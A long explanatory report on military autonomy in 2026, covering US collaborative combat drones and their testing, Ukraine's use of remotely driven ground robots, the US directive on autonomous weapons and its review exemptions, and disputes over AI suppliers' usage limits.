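The pilot gives the drones commands rather than steering them. In TWZ's *Coders In Fighter Squadrons Likely Coming As Drone Revolution Looms*, an Air Force officer said that software could already plan routes and fuel use and keep a drone in formation. A pilot could tell the drone to "fly formation off me", and it would hold a preset distance and position.

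In a General Atomics test in May 2026, a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to order an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone, to manoeuvre and change position, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in early October while both were flying, a first for the programme. A Taiwanese news report, 曾 (2026), *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, adds that the pilot gave general tactical orders to a single drone, whose software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

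This delegation does not extend to weapons. After the YFQ-44A fired its first missile, the U.S. Air Force statement *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one. In it, General Dale White said the tests confirmed that the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

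These two claims are compatible if the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and authorises the shot, and the software then flies the drone into range, prepares the missile and releases it. The Pentagon would call this semi-autonomous. The claims conflict if the "parameters" are an area and a type of aircraft, and the software picks which aircraft to shoot, which the Pentagon would call autonomous. The Air Force presumably means the first arrangement, since it calls the drones semi-autonomous, but White's wording would cover both.

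The policy has also sounded looser in the past. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Live, live, die* (2022) expected "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future" when the drones used weapons. Strictly speaking, a person on the loop can only stop an attack, but the official may not have been using the phrase that precisely.

Even under the stricter rule, no person is involved in the last part of the attack. The AIM-120, the missile in these tests, switches on its own radar as it nears the target, much like the Patriot interceptor that found Nathan White's aircraft. The pilot's authorisation can be no more reliable than the information about the target at that moment, some of which may come from the drone.

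### From a simulator to a live missile

The idea that software could fly a fighter in combat gained credibility in August 2020, when DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that fought one another in a simulator. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, calls the victory decisive and says it helped show that AI could become part of military aviation.

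The simulation favoured the software. The software received exact information about its opponent's position, which no sensor provides in a real fight, and it often won with head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid pilots to practise. Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. They made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. In September 2023, the X-62A fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time but did not need to during the dogfights. The Air Force did not say which aircraft won. TWZ, the defence news site that published Rogoway's article, has since reported that an X-62A with an infrared sensor intercepted a T-38 jet acting as the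 enemy.

These trials are good evidence that software can fly a fighter aggressively and follow safety limits. They did not test whether it could tell friend from enemy, which Patriot crews failed to do in 2003, because each fight had a single opponent whose identity was known.

The strongest evidence for teaming with live weapons comes from an Australian trial in December 2025, when an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile. An F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and shared the data, and the MQ-28 moved into a firing position. An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft, rather than the fighter's crew, authorised the shot. The trial took place over a test range, where the participants knew the intended target and nobody was trying to disrupt the links between them.

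The American drones have fired only at "digital" targets, which existed only in software. The YFQ-44A did so in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A in November, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). Both drones had earlier carried dummy missiles to test the aircraft's handling and the data link to the weapon. The live shots tested whether a real missile would leave the aircraft safely after an operator's command, but could not show whether it would have hit a target.

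Larger trials have begun. The MQ-28 took part in Valiant Shield, a big military exercise, earlier in 2026. On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Nevada for their own first large exercise, Emerald Flag in Florida. Flight trackers showed two of each type flying the roughly 1,785 miles, according to *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). An officer in the unit preparing the drones for service said the exercise would be the first live test, though a small one, of the whole chain of steps in an attack.

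The programme also had a serious accident in April 2026, when a YFQ-42 crashed. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, blamed a glitch in a new high-performance autopilot. This is the manufacturer's own account. If it is correct, the fault was in the basic software that keeps the aircraft in the air, rather than in the harder functions of choosing targets or obeying a pilot.

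### Home, or on alone

When an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of actions that people approved beforehand, such as flying to a safe area and then home. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, points out in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that people therefore know what the aircraft will do on its own. He warns that the newer software may not follow such a script.

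Designers can program a wingman to respond in several ways when it loses its link. It can go home, which is predictable but ends its part in the mission. In the earlier example of one F-35 and three drones, jamming that sent all three drones home would remove six of the ten missiles without the enemy firing a shot. The wingman can also stay and do tasks that don't need a weapon, such as watching the area with its sensors or drawing the enemy's attention. Or it can finish an attack that the pilot authorised before the link failed. A person still made that decision, but it can soon be out of date, because a drone flying at 900 km/h covers 15 kilometres a minute and the aircraft it is chasing may have turned away or crossed into civilian airspace.

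If the drone instead looks for a new target and attacks it, it is no longer working in a team with the pilot. Like the Harpy, it then attacks without anyone deciding what it hits, but it flies much faster and may be near friendly fighters and airliners.

The Air Force has promised that a human operator will keep command "at all times", which rules out letting a drone fire after it loses its link. Nobody can command an aircraft that receives no signals, so in practice the drone must hold fire until the link returns. That is a reasonable rule, but it would be the greatest handicap in a war with China, the war for which the Air Force is buying the drones, because China would jam the links if it could. After heavy losses, commanders would be tempted to relax the rule. If the drone can already carry out the whole firing sequence once a pilot has set the parameters, relaxing it might take more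 policy work than engineering.

The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of their drones to one another, and Search mentions tankers and ground stations as possible places for an operator. Handing over a drone would help if the enemy shot down the fighter whose pilot was controlling it. It would help less against jamming around the drone, which could block every operator's signals.

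Russia may have shot down one of its own large combat drones because it could no longer control the aircraft. The drone, the S-70 Okhotnik, is a jet-powered flying wing that Sukhoi designed to work with Russia's Su-57 fighter. On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed one aircraft shooting down another. The wreckage, which landed on Ukrainian-held ground, was that of an S-70, and analysts concluded that a Russian fighter, probably an Su-57, had fired the missile.

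Russia did not explain the incident. The usual inference is that the operators lost control of the drone as it flew towards Ukrainian territory, and that the fighter destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. That seems the most plausible reason for shooting down a rare and expensive prototype, although the pilot could have mistaken it for a Ukrainian aircraft. If the operators did lose control, the video cannot show whether the cause was jamming, a broken radio or a fault in the flight controls.

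Firing the missile only partly regained control, because Ukrainian specialists still got to examine the wreckage. The method also works poorly for larger groups, since an F-35 carrying four missiles and leading eight drones could not shoot them all down.

### The pilot's attention

Nobody has settled how many drones a pilot will command. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports past proposals ranging from three to eight drones per fighter. Search says the number depends on the job. He could land only one drone at a time with a joystick, but could perhaps manage hundreds patrolling fixed areas. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time to give a drone one command every five minutes. At the speed assumed above, the drone could fly 75 kilometres between commands.

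If each drone needs ten seconds of the pilot's attention per minute, three drones take up half the pilot's time. Eight would need 80 seconds per minute, which is impossible even for someone with no other tasks. A fighter pilot would reach this fan-out limit sooner than the OFFSET commanders did, because flying and staying alive come first.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force procurement officer, said in December 2026 that the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming", and that connecting everything risked "drowning people in the data". He wants software to turn sensor data into fairly simple choices about where to point and what to shoot, and compares the result to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

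The comparison with a phone is weak in one respect, because a phone's owner can usually tell when it has done the wrong thing. A pilot who sees a clear hostile symbol cannot tell whether three sensors agreed on it or the software resolved a disagreement among them. The Tornado's symbol looked just as clear on the Patriot crew's display. Simplifying the display will save time but will also make the pilot depend more on how the software handles doubtful cases.

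Someone who is not flying a fighter could command the drones instead. The operator in Australia's missile test sat in a large radar aircraft, which has more room for people and screens. Such aircraft have to stay further from the enemy, so this approach loses some of the advantage of a short link. The pilot closest to the drones would also have to talk to the operator rather than command the drones directly.

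### When a surprise is a mistake

Search's first experience with the programme's shared autonomy software came in the autumn of 2025, when he supervised the first live flight of one of these aircraft under its control. The task was to hold a given altitude and speed inside an area on a map, which an ordinary autopilot could have done. The software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and he ordered the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a collision.

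He does not think pilots should override everything they do not expect. An autopilot that does something strange is broken, but the new software is supposed to find solutions its operator has not thought of. If one corner of a patrol area closes, for example, a person would adjust the route slightly, while the software might cut across to cover more ground. If a pilot rejected every such surprise, the drone would be no more useful than an expensive remote-controlled one.

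Suppose a drone surprises its pilot 50 times in an exercise, and 40 of the surprises are improvements and ten are mistakes. If the pilot cannot tell which are which, overriding all of them is better when the average mistake does more than four times as much harm as the average improvement does good. On a wide, empty patrol area, a mistake may waste some fuel, and the pilot should probably let the drone carry on. In close formation, a mistake may kill the pilot, which outweighs the benefit of any better maneuver.

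Search proposes something similar but more formal. He wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software in any aircraft, which would rate each task by how hard it is for the machine, estimate the probability of different behaviours, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. This seems better than asking pilots to rely on instinct, but the probabilities would be hard to get. Most would have to come from simulators, and Search acknowledges that sensor data may be worse in a real mission and that software with an excellent record could fail because of a bug in its latest update. An enemy will also look for situations that the simulators left out.

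The programme separates the autonomy software from the airframe, which lets different drones share it, and the Air Force awarded contracts for each in June 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Pilots who learn to work with one drone should find the next one familiar, and engineers can correct a fault once for several types. But sharing software also makes a common-mode failure more serious, because it could affect Furies and Vengeances together.

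Officers mainly describe trust as something pilots lack. A speaker in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* said that pilots must be able to trust the drones to do as asked, and cited the VISTA flights as a way to build that trust. The officer preparing the drones for Emerald Flag hoped that flying together would build it too. Pilots do need some confidence to fly close to a machine that could hit them, and Marine Corps officers still consider that danger a challenge.

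Too much trust is also dangerous, as the Patriot accidents showed, and people acquire it through uneventful flights. Pilots would learn better when to trust the software if exercises included some failures they weren't told about beforehand. Those failures would also make the drones look worse, which is a drawback for a programme seeking money from Congress.

### Are $30 million drones cheap?

The planned fleet has grown quickly. Kendall planned to have more than 100 drones delivered or on order by 2029. In April 2026 the Air Force told Congress it would buy more than 150 before the 2031 financial year, and by September the goal had risen to at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

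Funding is not yet high enough to buy 500 drones by 2032. Congress provided $678 million for development in 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports, and the Air Force then asked for nearly $1 billion to start buying the drones in 2027. At $30 million each, that would pay for about 33. Buying 500 from 2027 to 2032 would require an average of 83 a year, which would cost $2.5 billion annually and $15 billion in total, not including fuel, repairs or missiles.

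Critics say that aircraft at this price cost too much to provide the cheap mass that the Air Force describes. Even during the 2024 budget debate, when Kendall was suggesting $20 million per drone, the House Armed Services Committee thought the price had to fall a long way for the Air Force to afford enough of them to deter China, according to Defense Daily's *HASC CCA Proposal Would Require Significant Unit Cost Drop*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality* notes that a thousand aircraft costing millions of dollars each are cheap only in relative terms. For the price of one $30 million wingman, Russia could make more than 850 Gerans at the $35,000 each that CSIS assumed.

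The programme's defenders can answer that a Geran is the wrong comparison, because it flies to a fixed place and explodes, while a wingman has to keep up with a fighter, carry radar-guided missiles and return to fly again. Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* explains that the programme exists because the Air Force needs more aircraft to fight an equal opponent and cannot afford to make them all crewed fighters. A $30 million drone costs a third as much as a $90 million F-35.

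Drone wingmen save money on aircraft only if they survive often enough. If an F-35 is lost on one sortie in 100, aircraft losses average $900,000 per sortie. A drone at a third of the price costs the same per sortie if the enemy shoots it down three times as often, and the plan is to send the drones where the danger is greatest. At higher loss rates, the drones no longer save money on aircraft, but they still save pilots, who take years to train and whose lives the Air Force would pay a great deal to protect anyway.

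Losses could also shrink the fleet quickly. If all 500 drones flew once a day and one in 20 failed to return each time, fewer than 250 would be left after two weeks. If one in 100 failed to return, about 434 would be left. Russia can lose thousands of Gerans a month because its factories replace them, but the Air Force's plan works out to about seven new wingmen a month.

The Air Force's later batch of drones, Increment 2, may be cheaper. Rogoway expects that they could differ greatly in appearance and cost from the Fury and the Vengeance. Some savings would probably come from reducing speed, range or sensors, but a drone that loses too much of these cannot accompany a fighter. Unless the drones become cheaper or can be built much faster, commanders would probably start holding them back after the first heavy losses, and pilots would again have to fly into the places where the drones were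 supposed to go first.

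## Ground robots in place of assault infantry in Ukraine

Ukraine's army is short of soldiers, and it sends remotely driven ground robots where Russian drones would probably kill people on foot. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported an attack by 28 armed robots near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, which Russian drones apparently stopped. Robots have been far more useful for carrying supplies than for attacking, and both jobs still take many people.

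### Too few soldiers

*'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that Ukrainian front-line units often had only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers held five to ten kilometres of front. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000. Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps that attacks with ground robots. "We will never have more personnel," he said, according to an RBC-Ukraine report that cited CNN.

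Drones have made the shortage worse. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that so many Russian first-person-view drones now fly near the front that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring supplies or collect the wounded. Moving 500 kilograms on foot can take ten soldiers, UNITED24 Media reports, and rescuing one casualty can put a medic and two stretcher-bearers at risk. One robot can carry a 500-kilogram load several times in a night.

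### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Most of what is known about the November attack comes from the Russian side. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* cites Russian Telegram channels, which said that the Third Army Corps sent 28 robots, of which two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at Russian positions. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the channels said that Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots, and first-person-view drones and drones dropping munitions then drove them off.

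A second article, 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), places the fighting by the Chornyi Zherebets river and says no Ukrainian infantry took part. It credits Igal Levin, an Israeli military commentator, with first pointing out visual evidence of the battle. Because of this evidence, armed robots were probably there, but the details of their number, their weapons and the outcome still come from Russian accounts. Russian bloggers had a reason to exaggerate an attack that their own side had repelled. They also called it an alarm signal, perhaps to push their army to catch up.

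If the figures are right, the 18 robots with anti-tank launchers had 36 shots in total and nobody there to reload them. At an assumed 5 km/h, a robot would also need 24 minutes to cross two kilometres of open ground, which gives drone crews time to try to hit it several times.

In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) concedes that the Russian drones won but expects this to matter little. Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of such robots, he argues, and a later attack of the same size could succeed. Larger numbers could overwhelm the Russian drone crews, but because the robots are so slow, that might take far more than 28.

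Suppressing the defenders' drones may work better. During Operation Vivaldi, the corps' offensive in the same area that autumn, Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War took this as a sign of Ukrainian drone superiority. The armoured vehicles were presumably easier to spot than small robots, so control of the air just above the battlefield seems to have mattered more than whether a vehicle had a crew.

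Ukrainian brigades had attacked using only robots before the Lyman attack, which 24 Kanal's headline calls the first such attack in history. UNITED24 Media reported that in an earlier assault by the Khartiia brigade, ground and aerial robots destroyed Russian positions and provoked a reaction, which let the brigade launch a second assault and secure a foothold. NV reported that in July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked fortifications in Kharkiv region with drones and explosive ground robots, without infantry. The 24 Kanal article also mentions an attack in May 2026 with three robots, one of which delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter.

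The Lyman attack was new mainly in its size. By October, NC13 claimed to have carried out more than 60 assault and special operations with robots in nine months, along with 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines, according to *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026).

### Thirty thousand missions a month

Ukraine's defence ministry has published monthly totals for ground robot missions, which Укрінформ's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) lists:

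| Month of 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

These add up to about 171,000 missions, with roughly 1,000 a day in October. By comparison, NC13 carried out about one assault or special operation every four or five days. The Ukrainian agency describes all the missions as supply or evacuation. Farrell writes that the vast majority were simple supply runs, but that the work also includes strikes, reconnaissance and laying mines.

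Farrell adds that units log each successful mission and earn points, which they can spend on equipment. They therefore have good reason to record every success, although officials verify the entries. The totals do not show how many robots set out and failed to arrive.

Much of the growth in missions came from more units using robots. InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and early June. This works out at about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May. If missions per unit have stayed near that level, further growth needs new crews as well as new robots.

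Battalion commander Andrii Kupriianov estimated in November that robots handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' front-line supply work, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Small Wars Journal gives the same share for all Ukrainian front-line logistics. The national figure seems less certain, since the Third Army Corps is among the most enthusiastic users of robots.

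Ground robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, because of drones and mines, a commander in the Khartiia brigade told Mukhina (2026) for *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*. If robots were lost that fast everywhere, October's missions would have used up 7,800 to 10,500 robots. The true figure is probably lower, because some parts of the front are quieter.

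### Who runs an attack without soldiers

Reuters journalists watched NC13 at work in a command centre in Kharkiv region, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. Operators sat at screens holding controllers, fired a robot's machine gun at a line of trees, and talked to one another over Discord, a messaging service popular with gamers. Mechanics prepared the vehicles in a workshop near the front. In one operation, a robot with a machine gun held back a Russian assault while crews struck the attackers with aerial drones.

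Software has a small part in this. The manufacturer DevDroid has added a system that helps operators notice people and movement at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute. According to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*, Ukraine aims to automate most steps but always have a person decide whether to move, fire or detonate. 24 Kanal writes that large drones drop some robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and that these robots then advance "autonomously", but it does not explain which decisions are automated.

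The accounts of the Lyman attack give no crew numbers. Suppose each robot had its own driver, and every four robots had one mechanic and a two-person drone crew watching over them. The 28 robots would then need 28 drivers, 14 drone crew members and seven mechanics, or 49 people, not counting commanders. If the corps sent the robots in four waves of seven, seven drivers could steer all of them, but the Russians would face only seven robots at a time.

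A robot that needs constant steering can be left alone for almost no time, so one driver can control only about one robot. The commanders in OFFSET could direct dozens of robots because the robots planned their own routes across a town that the teams had mapped. Ukraine cannot have one person direct a similar number in an assault until its robots can cross rough ground without a driver.

In 2025 a robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, held a position for 45 days with no soldier beside it. Charter97 (2026) reports that a crew about four kilometres from the front serviced it every two days, which took four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries. Small Wars Journal adds that drones watched the area continuously and passed targets to a remote operator. Keeping one operator and one drone pilot on duty at all times in eight-hour shifts would take at least six people,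 plus the service crew. The robot may not have saved much manpower compared with a few soldiers in a trench and the others needed to relieve and supply them, but it kept everyone out of the trench.

All of this depends on a working communications link. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, directed many of the strike drones and other uncrewed systems in Operation Vivaldi. Hills do not block this link, but one outage could stop many machines at once, as happened to the US Navy's boats off California. A ground robot that loses contact can stand still, which makes it less dangerous to bystanders than a drone that keeps flying over a city, but standing still during an attack makes it easy to destroy.

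### Why driving is harder than flying

A flying drone has few obstacles to avoid, so its software can often steer it straight to its destination. A ground robot has to find a way round craters, fallen trees and wire, and judge whether mud will bear its weight. Its camera is close to the ground, where grass can hide a ditch or a mine. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) compares the task with that of self-driving cars, which still struggle even though roads have markings and rules. Putting the computing power on the robot makes it more expensive, while putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on its communications link again.

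The radio link is also worse at ground level because hills and vegetation block the signal. 24 Kanal concludes that larger robot attacks will need fibre-optic cables or more onboard artificial intelligence.

Soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walk several kilometres under threat from drones to recover robots that get stuck in mud or run out of battery, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. A wrong turn by the software could therefore put people back in the danger that the robot was meant to spare them.

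The software is improving. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that in late November a Ukrainian regiment showed a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering it. The crew had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D map, and they watched for mines and Russian drones during the drive. This method suits a supply route that robots use every night, as long as shelling has not changed the route since the scan. It is much less suited to an assault, because the attackers would have to map ground that the enemy holds. But it could let one crew look after several supply robots, which would save more people than anything the armed robots have done so far.

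### Buildings, prisoners and trenches

Reuters reported in September that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. Stairs, closed doors and rubble stop most wheeled or tracked vehicles, and a robot carrying 20 kilograms of explosives can destroy a cellar but cannot find out who is in it. In November, EconoTimes summarised a Kyiv Independent report that two-person teams of Ukrainian scouts were still searching buildings on foot.

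Ground robots can take prisoners. At least two soldiers have surrendered to NC13's robots, its deputy commander told Reuters. This worked because the soldiers wanted to surrender and could follow instructions. A robot of this kind could not search them for weapons, bandage a wound or drag someone out of a collapsed dugout. Remote control has an advantage over weapons that choose their own targets, because a driver who sees raised hands on the screen can hold fire, but only while the picture is clear and up to date.

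Ground robots can hold ground in the sense of stopping an advance, but they can't do everything infantry do there. The Droid's gun kept Russian troops from advancing, but the robot ran on batteries, had limited ammunition, and could not have repaired a trench or checked whether someone was hiding nearby. In razomua.media's *A robot doesn't bleed*, Lev Pashko, chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov brigade, calls ground robots "workhorses" rather than replacements for soldiers. Even Zinkevych, who wants fully robotic assaults, told NV that infantry would come in afterwards to secure or occupy the territory.

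### Replaced, or moved to the rear

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that replacing infantry with ground robots is the next "revolution" in warfare. The corps wanted robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. NC13 says its robots have saved 6,000 lives.

By Zinkevych's explanation, that figure counts the people whom robots replaced on strike missions, not the deaths they prevented, which makes it less impressive. Zinkevych told Tucha that destroying a dugout and the infantry inside takes up to eight soldiers, and that the unit sent two explosive robots instead. Eight soldiers who would have survived therefore count as eight lives saved, and they could be counted again on the next mission. If one in ten would have died, 6,000 replacements would mean 600 lives saved, which is still a very good reason to use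 robots.

The comparison of eight soldiers with two robots also leaves out the drivers, drone crews and mechanics. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center says robots turn assault troops into operators, engineers and technicians who work outside the most dangerous zone. In another interview, it stresses that using more robots requires more operators, technicians and planners. Biletskyi's goal concerns troops at the front, so the corps could meet it without needing fewer people overall.

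This description fits assaults better than supply work. A robot that hauls 500 kilograms on each of several trips a night can carry as much as dozens of soldiers, so even with a crew of four or five, it reduces the number of people needed. In an attack, two single-use explosive robots may need nearly as many people to support them as the number of soldiers they replaced.

Moving people to the rear can still ease the shortage, because more people are able to do the work there. One of the 33rd Brigade's robot operators is 54, an age at which few soldiers could storm a trench. But operators need training, and the army does not have enough instructors. *Viktor Pavlov*, an interview about the 3rd Assault Brigade's school for robot operators, reports that the school has an eight-month waiting list and that its founders have to raise their own money because the state does not yet fund it.

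## Rules for human control: the US directive and the Geneva talks

The drivers of Ukraine's ground robots can hold fire when enemy soldiers raise their hands. No treaty specifically requires an army to have a person make that decision, so each government decides how much of an attack to leave to machines. The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. In November, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and settled for something much weaker.

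### What the directive requires

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and CSIS notes that his order also requires a yearly review. In August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (a second name for the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 text. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to US policy.

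The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", though Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, counts the word nearly two dozen times in the short document. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a Patriot crew with one minute to decide cannot study a target as a drone pilot can. But the vagueness also lets the Pentagon approve almost any arrangement as appropriate.

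The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, and test again if the software changes after the first operational tests. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to use the weapon with appropriate judgment. The directive counts jamming, decoys and confusion between people and machines as failures, along with software errors. By that definition, the shooting down of the Tornado in 2003 was a failure of the weapon system, even though much of the equipment worked as designed.

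The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get more input from an operator. Deveraux takes this to mean that a weapon needing new guidance must destroy itself or fly home if it cannot reach anyone, and calls this an extra burden for units under jamming. But the directive does not require a working link, so a weapon that loses contact but stays within its limits can apparently carry on.

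### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing is adequate, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If engineers substantially change the software, or the services want to use the weapon against different targets or in different surroundings, it may need both approvals again.

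Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or saturation attacks, as long as the targets are equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking equipment
- non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical force, such as some electronic weapons

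The exemption for defence makes sense because incoming missiles leave little time to act. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to attack, so Patriot's automatic mode would apparently qualify despite the accident that killed Nathan White. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and training. A senior review might still have been useful, because testers had found one of Patriot's classification faults before the war and nobody had corrected it.

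The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the general rules on testing and human judgment. Outsiders have little idea how strict the reviewers are. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the process to specific weapons.

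### A radar hunter, a swarm and a wingman

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends less on how advanced it is than on who selects the target:

| Use | Category in the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a radar that a person has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harpy-type weapon searching an area for radars | Autonomous | Yes |
| Swarm attacking targets that an operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
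| Swarm choosing what to attack while an operator can stop it | Supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Drone wingman firing at an aircraft that a pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone wingman choosing which aircraft to shoot in an area | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if they have no autonomous mode. A weapon like the Mini Harpy, which has both modes, would need review even if its buyers promised to keep a person in control. This rule is sensible because a commander could otherwise switch an unreviewed weapon to autonomous mode after it entered service. The directive does not forbid weapons that find and attack radars on their own. Reviewers could approve one that attacks only a narrow class of military radars and searches a set area for a set time before stopping. They would find it much harder to justify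 one that searches over a city for nine hours.

The supervised swarm is a harder case. In the earlier example of a veto, the operator can stop the swarm but has time to examine only three of the 30 targets, which is not useful supervision. The requirement to test for unexpected behaviour would help if testers flew the drones in groups as large as those the army plans to use. Testing a single machine would miss faults like the one that caused the US Navy's boat collision.

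A drone wingman could avoid senior review if the pilot selects every target, but the pilot would not have to select each aircraft individually. The directive treats a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, so a pilot could authorise an attack on a formation and let the drone choose among its members. If the formation scatters, the problem Tan described with the tanks arises. If the Air Force later let the drone search for targets after losing its link, that would be a new autonomous mode and would require senior approval. The Air Force's promise that a person will make every decision to fire goes beyond the directive, and the service could withdraw it without changing the directive.

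### Pressure from both sides in 2026

Under its Pentagon contract, the US AI company Anthropic would not allow the military to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon, which wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic.

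The Pentagon's position has some merit, since a government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. But "any lawful use" is a poor test of reliability, because a weapon can be lawful in principle and still mistake a tractor for a tank. A supplier probably knows more about how its model fails than an officer who has just received it, so a supplier's refusal deserves attention even if the company should not make the final decision. The directive requires the Pentagon to show that the AI in a weapon works under realistic conditions, but it does not settle such disputes.

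Trump's June memorandum further reduced suppliers' power. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that anyone who wants to "disable, degrade, or modify" AI that the armed forces depend on needs prior approval. This protects soldiers from a company switching off their equipment during a battle, but slow approval could delay an urgent correction if a supplier discovered that its software was attacking the wrong targets.

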